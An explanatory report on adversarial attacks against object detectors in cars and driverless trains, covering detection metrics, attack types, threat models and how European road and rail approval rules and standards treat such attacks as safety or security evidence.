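# Adversarial attacks on object detectors in cars and trains, and their use as safety evidence

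## Object detectors, adversarial attacks and safety approval: the basics

An object detector is a neural network that takes a camera image and outputs boxes around the objects in it, each with a class such as "person" or "car" and a confidence score. Cars use detectors to find pedestrians, other vehicles, signs and traffic lights. Developers of driverless trains want to use them to find people and obstacles on the track. Over roughly the past decade, researchers have shown that slightly altering the image, or putting a suitable pattern into the scene, can make a detector miss an object or report one that isn't there. These manipulations are called adversarial attacks. In Europe and many other places, a manufacturer must show that a new type of car or train is acceptably safe and get a public authority's approval before it goes into service. The relevance of adversarial attacks to that demonstration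 of safety is far from settled.

### From an image to a list of boxes

Detectors of the YOLO family, which are common in industry, can turn a frame from a forward-facing camera into a set of boxes around objects, each with a class. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), the developer's own account of a recent version, describes two methods. In the conventional method, the network computes 8,400 candidate predictions per frame, however many objects are in view. Each candidate consists of four numbers that define a box and one score per class. Software then drops every candidate whose best score is below a confidence threshold set by the system's designer. Several of the remaining boxes usually surround the same object, so the next step, non-maximum suppression, keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes the others that overlap it heavily. In the newer method, the network learns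 to give a single prediction per object. It outputs at most 300 boxes and needs no suppression step, but the designer still has to choose a threshold.

Much of the early attack research targeted Faster R-CNN, an older detector that first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies each region.

An attacker can make a pedestrian disappear from the output by pushing the scores of the candidate boxes around her below the threshold, without having to erase the boxes themselves.

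Unlike a detector, a classifier gives one label to a whole picture and no position, and a segmentation network labels individual pixels. Segmentation suits things with awkward outlines, such as a lane or a railway track. Some sign-reading systems use a detector to find the sign and then a classifier to read the cropped picture.

### Overlap, precision, recall and mAP

To score a detector, people first mark the true boxes by hand. A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps a true box sufficiently. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Two equal squares, one shifted sideways by half its width, have an IoU of only one third. *Cognitive-YOLO* (2025), a paper on automated detector design, describes the two common conventions. One accepts an IoU of 0.50 or more. The other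 is stricter and averages the results over thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05.

Suppose an image shows two people and a car, and the detector produces four boxes.

| Predicted class | Confidence | What the box lies on | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| person | 0.95 | first person | 0.80 |
| car | 0.90 | the car | 0.75 |
| person | 0.70 | a signal post | 0 |
| person | 0.40 | second person | 0.60 |

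With a confidence threshold of 0.5 and a required IoU of 0.5, the detector finds the first person and the car, raises one false alarm at the signal post, and misses the second person. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, here 2/3. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, also 2/3. Lowering the confidence threshold to 0.3 raises recall to 3/3 and precision to 3/4. In practice, a lower threshold usually also brings more false alarms.

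Average precision does not depend on a single confidence threshold. For each class, the evaluator goes down the list of detections in order of confidence and plots precision against recall. Average precision is the area under that curve after its zigzags are smoothed out. For "person" in the example, precision is 1 up to a recall of one half and 2/3 from there to full recall, which gives ½ × 1 + ½ × 2/3 = 0.83. For "car" it is 1. The mean over the classes, mAP (mean average precision), is 0.92. With a required IoU of 0.65, the box on the second person would no longer count, and mAP would fall to 0.75.

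So a detector can have an mAP of 0.92 and still miss a person at the confidence threshold the vehicle uses. Average precision depends only on the order of the scores, so an attack that halved all four confidences would leave mAP at 0.92. But no box would reach the threshold of 0.5, and recall would be zero.

Recall is closer to what a safety engineer wants to know. *safe.trAIn* (Zeller, 2025) is a keynote by a Siemens engineer on a German research project for a driverless regional train. Based on the performance of human drivers, Zeller set a target that the system may fail in 1% of cases when there is something to detect. The keynote equated this probability of failure on demand with 1 minus recall, to be measured on a set of test scenarios. This holds only if the scenarios resemble what the train will meet in service.

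### What depends on the detector in a car and on a train

The harm a missed object can do depends on whether a driver is also watching the road. The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) grades driving automation from level 0, none, to level 5, full automation. At level 2, the car steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver watches the road. At level 3, the driver may look away but has to take over on request. A level 4 car needs no driver within its operational design domain, meaning the places, speeds, weather and light its makers designed it for. Attacks can also target parts of the system other than the object detector. Besides attacks on sign recognition and vehicle detection, *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) lists published attacks on lane segmentation, laser-scanner (lidar) perception and the prediction of other vehicles'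 paths.

Railways classify automation by grade (GoA). At GoA 1, a driver runs the train. At GoA 2, the train starts and stops automatically, but a driver in the cab still watches for obstructions. GoA 3 trains have an attendant but no driver, and GoA 4 trains have no staff on board. Nuremberg has had a driverless underground for years, but the operator tightly controls its surroundings. Zeller's overview reported research but no product for open main lines, and identified object detection in a natural environment as the key technical challenge.

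A driverless train has to detect people on the track, such as workers, trespassers or playing children, and heavy obstacles that could injure its passengers, such as trees, rocks, cars and other trains. On lines without signalling in the cab, it would also have to read the lineside signals. *Driving-Over Detection in the Railway Environment* (2026) covers another task a driver would otherwise do, noticing that the train has hit or run over something.

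According to *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026), a survey, systems with an on-board camera first locate the rails and then search for obstacles within that region. In principle, an attacker could therefore target the first step instead of the obstacle detector. If the system misplaces the track, a person can end up outside the searched region, where even a flawless obstacle detector would not help. Trams fall between cars and trains. A tram driver drives by sight, much as a car driver does, and a detector may at first serve as an assistant to that driver.

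### How attacks differ

An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input, chosen by optimisation to make the network err. In Yan and Yin's formulation, the attacker replaces the image x with x + δ and searches for a δ that causes an error, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Under the most common way of measuring δ, this limit means that no colour value in the image may change by more than ε. When ε is small, people see no difference.

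An adversarial patch attack limits where the image may change instead of how much. The attacker may use any colours within one region, so the pattern is plainly visible, but someone can print it and put it on a wall or a sign. In *DPATCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) pasted a patch of 20 by 20 pixels into the top left corner of test images, and the mAP of a Faster R-CNN detector fell from 75.10% to 0.98%. The patch did not have to cover the objects that the detector missed. This was a digital experiment with full control over the pixels, so it doesn't show whether the patch would still work if it were printed and filmed by a camera.

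In an example from Liu and colleagues, an earlier patch that Google researchers had built to attack classifiers had no effect on the detector Faster R-CNN. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) explains that detectors are harder to attack because they process a whole scene rather than one localised object, and because the attacker has to deal with both whether an object is present and what it is. The many results against classifiers therefore can't be assumed to hold for detectors without testing.

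Attacks can be grouped by their effect into hiding, appearing and altering attacks. A hiding attack makes a real object go undetected, an appearing attack creates a detection of an object that isn't there, and an altering attack changes the class the detector assigns to an object. The names vary between papers. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* calls the first two "disappearance" and "creation" attacks, and *TPatch* (2024), which describes a patch switched on by a sound signal, uses "altering" only for attacks on classifiers. On a railway, the hiding attack is the obvious danger. An appearing attack stops the train and delays it, and on a road such an attack may also cause a rear-end collision.

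For an appearing attack, human observers must also not see the object as the sign the detector reports, a condition set out in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025). Otherwise a real stop sign would count as an attack, because it makes a detector report a stop sign. In the paper's user study, 21% of participants took its own patterns for a normal sign, compared with 68% for a rival method whose pattern contained the word STOP. The paper does not accept the rival pattern as an appearance attack, because most people saw it as a sign, as the network did.

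Researchers usually summarize an attack experiment by its attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attack causes the intended error. The rate depends on what counts as a trial. *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018), for instance, counted video frames, so an attack that hides a stop sign in nine frames out of ten has a 90% success rate, even though the detector detected the sign in the tenth.

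Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's parameters and can compute directly which pixel changes lower a given score. An attacker without the parameters must use a black-box attack, either querying the system and observing its outputs, or building the attack on another network and relying on it to work against the target too, which is called transfer. *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) assumes an attacker who can modify a traffic sign but has no access to the recognition system in the victim's car. *TPatch* gives the attacker more, including knowledge of similar algorithms and a camera of the same model.

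Adversarial attacks can transfer strongly from one detector to another. A patch that Liu and colleagues trained on a YOLO detector cut the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 75.10% to 1.72%. But Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, found that perturbations transferred better between networks of the same architecture than between different ones. Keeping a detector's parameters secret therefore gives some protection, but how much has to be tested.

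### Why an attack is unlike rain

Rain, dirt and motion blur also degrade camera images, and engineers have long tested for them. In an adversarial attack, however, the attacker chooses the change. Perturbations chosen this way by Xie and colleagues reduced the mAP of a Faster R-CNN detector from 72.07% to 3.36%. When they randomly shuffled the same perturbations and added the shuffled versions to the images, mAP was 71.97%. The size of the changes therefore cannot explain the drop, since shuffling left it the same.

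Theory supports this, at least for classifiers. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) compares the smallest change that flips a classifier's decision with the amount of noise in a random direction needed to flip it. If the image consists of d numbers and the boundary between the classes is nearly flat, the random noise has to be about √d times larger. A colour image of 640 by 640 pixels has about 1.2 million numbers, so the factor is around 1,100. An attacker who can choose the best change within a random 1% of the dimensions needs one only 10 times the minimum. Neither rain nor a patch corresponds exactly to the mathematics.

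Good test results under random disturbances are therefore weak evidence of how a detector will handle disturbances chosen by an attacker. An operator can estimate how often heavy rain will cause failures by combining how often it falls on a line with the detector's results on rainy images. Attacks have no such natural frequency, because someone decides to carry them out and can reprint a pattern that has worked once. Zeller's 1% target assumes that demands arise independently of the detector's weak spots, but an attacker looks for those spots.

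### Approval, safety and security

In type approval, an authority confirms that a type of road vehicle meets the legal requirements, so that the manufacturer can sell more vehicles of that type without having each one examined. Trains need an authorisation, which permits a vehicle or vehicle type to run on specified networks under specified conditions. For complex systems, the applicant commonly supports the request with a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Test results become evidence only through that argument. Zeller asked about machine learning metrics on one slide, "Is this really 'evidence'? For what?" A recall of 99%, for example, supports a safety case only once someone has stated which objects and conditions it covers and why that is enough.

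Engineers distinguish safety, which concerns harm from unintended failures, from security, which concerns intentional harm. In safety analysis, they work out what can fail, how often and how badly. In security analysis, they start from an attacker with certain goals, knowledge and means, and they seldom have statistics on how often such attacks will happen. Both failures and attacks can injure a person on the track, but whether a test is classed as safety or security determines which team runs it and which document reports it.

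The word "certified" causes trouble here because it has two unrelated meanings. In approval work, a certified product is one that an authority or a recognised body has examined and accepted. In machine learning, certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation within a stated set changes a stated output. Yan and Yin present one well-known form for classifiers, randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most frequent answer. The guarantee holds for all changes up to the radius

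R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where σ is the strength of the noise, p_A and p_B bound the probabilities of the most frequent class and of its nearest rival, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, R is about 0.58. If colour values run from 0 to 1, turning a single one from 0 to 1 is already a change of length 1 and lies outside the guarantee. Such a network is "certified" in the mathematical sense while a sticker could still defeat it, and no authority need ever have looked at it. A vehicle with full approval, for its part, may contain a detector about which nobody has proved anything.

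Adversarial tests come from security research. They show how a detector responds to inputs deliberately sought out to make it fail, while an approval authority asks how the vehicle will behave under its intended conditions of use. This difference raises the question of whether a security test can count as evidence of safety.

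## What road and rail approval rules require

None of the main European approval rules for cars and trains states how well an object detector must withstand adversarial attacks. Several require the manufacturer to consider deliberate manipulation, and an authority can refuse approval if the manufacturer has not done so. But the security provisions mostly concern hacking into a vehicle's software or data links, and it is often open to interpretation whether they also cover a printed pattern in the street.

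UN and EU regulations are law where they apply, while standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. An applicant who follows a recognised standard can usually convince an assessor more easily. Committees publish a technical specification or a "publicly available specification" (PAS) when a field is still too unsettled for a full standard.

One case is useful for comparing the road and rail rules. Someone fixes a printed pattern to a wall beside a road or railway line, and the detector in an approaching vehicle misses a person standing in front of the pattern, even though nobody has touched the vehicle or its software.

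### Cyber security rules for cars

The main law on vehicle cyber security in Europe is *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Countries that apply UNECE vehicle regulations use them in their own type approvals. Regulation 155 covers cars, vans, lorries, buses, trailers and motorcycles that have at least one electronic control unit. The manufacturer first needs a certificate, valid for at most three years, for its processes for managing cyber risks. It must then carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment for each vehicle type, protect the vehicle against the risks it finds, and test before approval whether the protection works. The authority also tests a vehicle, alone or with the manufacturer, and concentrates on the risks rated high. It must refuse approval if the risk assessment is incomplete or the manufacturer's testing is insufficient.

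It isn't clear whether the UNECE regulation covers an adversarial pattern on a wall. It defines cyber security as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and a manufacturer could argue that the pattern threatens no component. But it defines a "threat" as any potential cause of an unwanted incident that may harm a system, an organisation or a person, and a pattern that hides a pedestrian fits that definition. Manufacturers must consider the threats listed in an annex and any other relevant risk. The annex doesn't list adversarial patterns. Its closest entries are interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors, and manipulation of the information a sensor collects, for which it gives the example of a magnet held to a gearbox sensor.

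The countermeasures that the same annex lists for sensor attacks do nothing about an adversarial poster. Against interference with sensors, it prescribes security controls for systems with remote access. Against manipulated sensor information, it prescribes measures to prevent and detect unauthorised access. For attempts to evade a vehicle's monitoring systems, the annex recommends comparing data from different sources, which is more useful here. In a car with both camera and radar, this could mean checking whether the radar detects an object that the camera misses. If a listed measure is irrelevant or insufficient, the regulation requires the manufacturer to use another that is appropriate.

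The legal duties of protection and testing therefore depend on whether the manufacturer includes the attack in its risk assessment. Attacks on detectors have been published for years, so a manufacturer would find it hard to defend leaving them out. After approval, the manufacturer must still keep the assessment current, watch for new attacks, and confirm to the authority at least once a year that its countermeasures still work.

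UNECE lets national authorities set the required level of performance. Each authority must upload its methods and minimum performance levels to a shared database at least 14 days before first granting an approval under them. Other authorities may comment, and if they still disagree, a UN working party agrees on a common interpretation. An authority could therefore set a threshold for attacks on detectors, but it is not required to.

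Manufacturers commonly use ISO/SAE 21434, a voluntary standard from 2021, for the risk assessment. It describes how to identify what an attacker could damage, work out possible attack paths, and rate the harm and feasibility of each attack. It does not require a particular technology or level of robustness. Regulation 155 mentions the standard only in a footnote, as an example of what an authority's staff should know.

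### Safety rules for cars

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics, whether the cause is a broken chip or a programming error. The pattern on the wall causes no such malfunction. The camera works, and the software computes what its developers programmed and trained it to compute.

ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning the risk that remains when every part works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation, for instance when a camera system overlooks a pedestrian in dark clothes. The standard excludes cyber security threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use, although a missed detection caused by a pattern seems to fit this description.

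ISO 21448 applies when an ordinary advertisement happens to confuse the detector and it misses a pedestrian, but if someone designed the advertisement to do this, the failure is a security matter. The same weakness in the network may cause both failures, so a safety team can have good reason to look at attack test results even though the attack itself is outside its standard.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It sets out how to develop an argument that the AI is safe, in four phases from choosing the AI approach to verification and validation, but it doesn't specify any AI safety requirements that a system must meet (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025, *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*).

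EU law covers both the safety and the security of driverless vehicles in one approval file. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) applies to fully automated vehicles that carry people or goods in a predefined area or on a predefined route, and to automated parking. Its concept of operational safety covers hazards that arise without any system fault, such as a false or missed detection. The vehicle must be free of unreasonable risk, meaning that the overall risk must be no higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations.

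The manufacturer's hazard analysis has to include "intentional tampering" with the automated driving system and cyber security threats to its safety. For the cyber threats, the European Commission refers the manufacturer to the analysis under Regulation 155. Hanging up a poster with an adversarial pattern isn't tampering with the system in the ordinary sense, so this attack is also left to Regulation 155, whose list of threats doesn't mention such patterns. The vehicle must also be protected against unauthorised access, but this attack doesn't require access to the vehicle.

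A strict assessor could also use the detection requirements to request a test with an adversarial pattern. The vehicle must detect and respond to pedestrians, obstacles and traffic signs within its operational design domain, and the authority must check scenarios that are critical for detection. One example in the text is an object that is difficult to detect. The text doesn't restrict the reason for the difficulty, so an adversarial pattern could qualify.

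The 2022 regulation sets some numerical performance requirements, but no minimum recall for the detector. For example, a vehicle with standing passengers may normally accelerate, brake or corner with no more than 2.4 m/s² in total. The manufacturer defines the acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data, the performance of careful human drivers and the state of the art. The authority then uses spot checks to judge whether the safety argument is understandable and logical and the test plans are robust enough.

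The EU rules for automated valet parking come closest to prescribing a detection test. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) exempts cars that park themselves from the EU limit of 1,500 registrations per type and year for driverless vehicles. These cars may drive at up to 30 km/h while parking. In one test, the car must stop for the "smallest relevant object" in its path at eight different kinds of location, such as behind a curve or at the top of a downward ramp. The manufacturer specifies this object, which is defined, slightly circularly, as the smallest vulnerable road user that the parking function can detect. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria and may add conditions. The standard test includes no patterned objects or backgrounds, but the authority could add them.

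### The UN regulation on automated driving

In June 2026 the UN announced worldwide rules for driverless cars, which *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) described as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) dated their adoption to 24 June, but the rules are not yet legally adopted. A notification of 30 July (United Nations, 2026) presented the text as a draft, UN Regulation No. 185, which will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object within six months. This period runs until the end of January 2027, so in October 2026 nobody can obtain an approval under the regulation.

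The draft depends less on measurement than traditional vehicle rules do. The co-chair of the drafting group explained that it relies more on a safety management system, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) summarises a parallel text that would require a comprehensive safety case and tests in simulation, on tracks and in real traffic.

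The accompanying guidance also has to specify which cyber security problems a manufacturer must report. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would replace "Safety-relevant ECU compromised" with any cyber security threat identified to a safety-relevant electronic control unit (ECU), which would include attacks that have not succeeded. But the new wording still refers to threats to an ECU, so a manufacturer could be unsure whether it has to report a poster that fooled the camera.

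### Rules for trains

The main legal requirement for trains is the common safety method, a risk assessment process set out in EU Regulation 402/2013. It applies to significant changes to the railway system, and a driverless train would be one. Walter and Hegemann (2024) describe the steps in *Safety Considerations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Train Maintenance*. The proposer of the change defines the system, identifies all reasonably foreseeable hazards and records them in a hazard log. For each hazard whose risk is not broadly acceptable, the proposer must follow a recognised code of practice, compare the system with a similar one already in use, or estimate the risk explicitly. The proposer must then show that the system meets the resulting safety requirements.

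Walter and Hegemann, who work for Deutsche Bahn, followed this process for a robot that photographs trains from below to find defects. A research institute examined automotive, medical, aviation and rail rulebooks for them and found none that comprehensively covered the safety of such a system. They also knew of no comparable system with long service experience, so they relied mainly on explicit risk estimation. The developers of a driverless train for open main lines are in a similar position, so if they enter the pattern on the wall in the hazard log, they also have to estimate its risk explicitly.

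A 2015 amendment added numerical targets to Regulation 402/2013. If a technical failure could directly cause an accident that affects few people but kills at least one, the proposer doesn't have to reduce the risk further after showing that the failure occurs at most 10⁻⁷ times per operating hour. For accidents that affect many people and kill several, the limit is 10⁻⁹. These targets are for failures of technical functions, so applying them to an adversarial poster would require guessing how often people will put one up.

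CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standardisation, issues the standards that rank below the law. EN 50126 describes how to manage reliability and safety over a railway system's whole life, and EN 50129 sets out what a safety case for electronic signalling systems must contain. EN 50716, from 2023, covers software for signalling and for trains and replaces EN 50128 and EN 50657. According to Zeller and Schnitzer, EN 50126 doesn't yet address machine learning, and EN 50716 describes its challenges only in abstract terms, in Annex C. The detailed requirements in EN 50716 concern things like coding standards, modular design and performance testing. They become stricter as the safety integrity level (SIL) rises, on a scale from 1 to 4 for how dependable a safety function has to be.

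Railway cyber security has its own technical specification, CLC/TS 50701, and IEC 63452 is the international standard intended to succeed it. Engineers following CLC/TS 50701 divide the system into zones, identify the connections between them and decide how much protection each needs. This works well for networks and radio links, but light entering a camera isn't a data connection in this sense, so an adversarial pattern on a wall will not appear in the analysis unless somebody thinks of it. The 2018 edition of EN 50129 connects security to safety by requiring a safety case to deal with IT security threats to safety functions.

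### The case for using UL 4600 in rail

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) argues that the existing EN 5012x standards, which include EN 50126, EN 50128 and EN 50129, cannot be used to validate a learned obstacle detector. The standards don't consider functions whose behaviour comes from machine learning. A neural network's safety depends on the choice of training and validation data as well as on the software, so a network programmed without error can still be unsafe if it was trained on the wrong images. The standards also don't yet cover driverless operation (GoA 3 and 4), so they set no limit on how often an obstacle detector may fail.

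Gleirscher and colleagues would keep the railway standards. They consider conventional methods sufficient for the part of the train that reacts to a reported obstacle or switches to a restricted mode when a sensor fails. For the detection function, they propose ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for the safety of autonomous products. Under this standard, a developer writes a safety case for the whole system, using checklists of what the argument should cover.

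They choose UL 4600 because it is intended for autonomous products of every type, although a railway may have to revise the checklists first. In an earlier study, Peleska and co-authors assessed an autonomous train design against UL 4600 and concluded that certification was feasible for metro and freight trains in open surroundings. Their assessment was qualitative, and no authority had approved a train on this basis. In Europe, an applicant could use UL 4600 to structure the safety case but would still have to follow Regulation 402/2013.

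The paper also states, citing only a video, that the US Department of Transportation has approved ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and UL 4600 for certifying autonomous road vehicles. This is easy to misread, because manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, which do not include these three.

UL 4600 gives no quantitative requirement for a given safety integrity level. Gleirscher and colleagues therefore took a limit of 10⁻⁷ dangerous misses per hour from other research on driverless trains. This is about one miss in 1,100 years of continuous operation and corresponds to SIL 3. They expect future railway standards to be no stricter. They calculate that a freight train with several redundant detection channels could meet this limit. They consider misses caused by hardware faults, environmental conditions and residual recognition errors, but not by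 attacks.

Researchers disagree on how to express failure rates, even when attacks are left out. Zeller's 1% target is a rate per obstacle, while the freight-train figure is a rate per hour. A detector that misses 1% of obstacles stays below 10⁻⁷ misses per hour only if the train meets an obstacle less than once in 100,000 hours. To judge whether that is realistic, an applicant has to know how often obstacles appear on the railway line.

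### The AI Act and ISO/IEC 24029

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, mentions adversarial examples by name. For high-risk AI systems, it requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks that use inputs designed to make a model err. This wording describes an adversarial pattern on a wall better than anything in the vehicle rules.

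But Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars and trains. As enacted in 2024, the AI Act lists the EU laws on motor vehicle approval and railway interoperability in Section B of its Annex I, and exempts the products they cover from nearly all its obligations. Instead, it amended those laws to require the Commission to take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts further technical rules on AI safety components. Article 15 will therefore affect the approval of a driverless car only through such rules. None of the six recitals explaining the purpose of the March 2026 amendment on automated parking mentions the AI Act.

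*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Commission's next technical rules matter more to car and train manufacturers than either date.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires only an appropriate level of robustness and cyber security, so it wouldn't set a threshold even if it applied directly. Walter and Hegemann found that the Act lacks the technical detail they needed for their safety work. They had already included its requirements for high-risk systems in their hazard log, although it was still unclear whether their inspection system would count as high-risk.

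ISO/IEC 24029, a series on the robustness of neural networks in any industry, helps testers state and check a robustness property, but they have to decide for themselves how large a set of perturbations a pedestrian detector must withstand. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical ways to assess robustness. Part 2, from 2023, covers formal methods, which can provide the kind of proof used in certified robustness.

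### No pass mark, and two teams

| Rule | Status in October 2026 | What it requires on attacks | Pass mark for a detector's robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Road** | | | |
| UNECE, Regulation 155 | Law | Risk assessment, protection and tests; lists sensor manipulation but not adversarial patterns | None; authorities set performance levels |
| European Commission, 2022/1426 | EU law | Analysis of tampering and of cyber threats, the latter under Regulation 155 | None; the manufacturer sets acceptance criteria |
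| European Commission, 2026/481 (parking) | EU law | No attack tests in the standard scenarios | None; the authority sets criteria for the driving tests |
| UN Regulation 185 | Draft; objections possible until the end of January 2027 | Reporting of cyber threats in line with Regulation 155, under proposed guidance | None reported; relies mainly on a safety case |
| ISO 26262 | Standard | Covers malfunctions, not attacks | None |
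| ISO 21448 | Standard | Excludes cyber security threats | None |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Publicly available specification | An argument that the AI is safe | None |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Standard | Threat analysis with ratings of harm and feasibility | None |
| UL 4600 | US standard | A safety case for the whole system | None |
| **Rail** | | | |
| Regulation 402/2013 | EU law | Assessment of all reasonably foreseeable hazards | None; has failure rates for technical functions |
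| EN 50126, EN 50129 | Standards | EN 50129: security threats to safety functions belong in the safety case | None |
| EN 50716 | Standard | Treats AI only in general terms | None |
| CLC/TS 50701, IEC 63452 | Technical specification and its intended successor | Threat analysis by zones and connections | None |
| **Both** | | | |
| AI Act, Article 15 | EU law; reaches vehicles and trains only through sector rules | Measures against adversarial examples, where appropriate | None |
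| ISO/IEC 24029 | Technical report and standard | Methods for assessing robustness | None |

An approval file can omit an attack that requires no access to the vehicle. The safety team leaves it out because ISO 21448 excludes cyber threats, and the security team because nobody has broken into anything. The European Commission requires makers of driverless vehicles to have effective communication channels between the two departments, but doesn't specify which must test the detector. For a car, the most direct remedy is to enter the attack in the risk assessment under Regulation 155 and refer to it in the safety analysis. For a train, the attack can be entered in the hazard log.

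The two teams would also judge the same result differently. The security rules require countermeasures that are proportionate to the risk, and tests that show they work. The EU's safety rules for driverless vehicles require that the overall risk not exceed that of a human driver. A human driver would normally see the person in front of the patterned wall, so the attack creates a risk that manual driving doesn't have. How much that risk matters in the comparison depends on how often people will try the attack, and none of the rules provides a way to estimate that.

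The applicant therefore has to propose a threshold, and the authority has to decide whether to accept it. Zeller and Schnitzer had to address "lack of robustness" as one of the AI-specific concerns in their safety case for a driverless regional train. They recommend breaking such a concern down for the particular use until it gives a requirement that can be checked, usually with a threshold for some metric. Because it may be impossible to determine clearly how a single concern affects the safety of the whole train, they have railway experts, safety engineers and AI specialists choose the threshold together, using their judgement. An assessor may still reject the threshold as too low, even if the detector meets it.

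## Defining the attacker and the hazard

A threshold for robustness means little until the applicant has stated which attacks it applies to. A detector may cope well with a pattern built for a different network but fail badly against one built using its own parameters. The applicant therefore needs a threat model, a written description of the attacker and the harm that could follow, before anyone runs a test. Testers who choose the attacker after seeing the results can unintentionally pick one that the detector withstands.

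### What a threat model contains

The table gives example threat models for two cases, a sticker on a stop sign and a pattern beside a railway. An applicant would have to justify each entry for the actual vehicle and route.

| Item | Sticker on a stop sign | Pattern worn or placed beside a railway |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Hiding or altering: the car does not report a stop sign | Hiding: the train does not report a person on the track |
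| Access to the model | None; the attacker works with public networks | None; the attacker works with public networks |
| Access to the scene | A few minutes at the sign, on any day | Level crossing, platform or street track, but no entry to fenced track |
| Budget | An ordinary printer | An ordinary printer |
| Time | Up to six months for one expert | Up to six months for one expert |
| Limits on the pattern | People still read the sign as a stop sign | No more than 0.6 m across |
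| Hazard | The car enters the junction and hits crossing traffic | The train brakes too late or not at all and hits the person |
| Simpler ways to the same result | Covering or removing the sign | Blocking the camera's view of the person |
| Left out | Tampering with training data or with images inside the car | The same, and light aimed at the lens |

The goal and the hazard need separate rows because a wrong detection doesn't hurt anyone by itself. A car that misses the sign may still stop, for instance because its map lists the junction. Under ISO/SAE 21434, analysts rate harm to road users on four levels, from negligible to severe, and here they would have to rate the collision rather than the missed sign.

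An assessor can use the row on what the model leaves out to judge how widely the test results apply. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, 2025) sorts attacks partly by whether they occur during data collection, training or use. A sticker attacks a finished network in use. Someone who tampers with the training images can plant a weakness that only a particular trigger sets off, and testing with a set of stickers may never reveal it.

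The assumption that an attacker has no access to the model is also stronger than it looks. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) includes among its attackers an analyst who buys a unit of the same type on the parts market and examines it in a laboratory for as long as necessary. It cites research in which measurements of a chip's power use or radiation revealed the parameters of machine learning models. Parts from a widely sold car are presumably easier to buy than parts from a small fleet of trains.

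### What a security evaluation adds

Machine learning papers usually report how often an attack succeeds under conditions its developers chose. A security analyst also has to ask whether anyone else could carry out the attack, and why they would choose it if something simpler worked as well.

*Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks* (Hamon and Junklewitz, 2023), a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, examined a published attack on sign recognition in this way. The attack, GRAPHITE, produces printed patches that make a classifier misread a traffic sign. The study used the white-box version, which starts with a pattern over the whole sign and adjusts it until the classifier misreads the sign in at least 80 of 100 simulated views. It then removes the regions that contribute least and adjusts the pattern again, repeating these steps until the attack fails,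 and keeps the last pattern that worked.

Hamon and Junklewitz needed considerable effort to reproduce the attack because the GRAPHITE paper left out settings, some of which were only in the code, and the code had faults they had to fix. Their version succeeded in 75.37% of simulated views, close to the original's 77.53%, but in only 54.97% of a different set of simulated views. The attack seems to be partly adapted to the views its developers used.

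A simulated change of perspective alone cut the patch attack's success rate from 70% to 23%. When this was combined with other simulated physical changes, such as a crooked patch, colours shifted in printing and a brighter scene, the rate was between 7% and 18%. In laboratory photographs of a real stop sign with patches printed on ordinary A4 paper, the attack worked fairly well under different lighting, but a small shift in the camera's angle could decide whether it worked.

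Hamon and Junklewitz concluded that such an attack on a real road would take significant resources and knowledge, which should lower the threat rating. They had limited time and tested one attack on one classifier, so the study doesn't show that attacks on signs are hard in general. The attack may also become easier, because much of the work went into repairing and completing code, which others could skip if someone published a working version.

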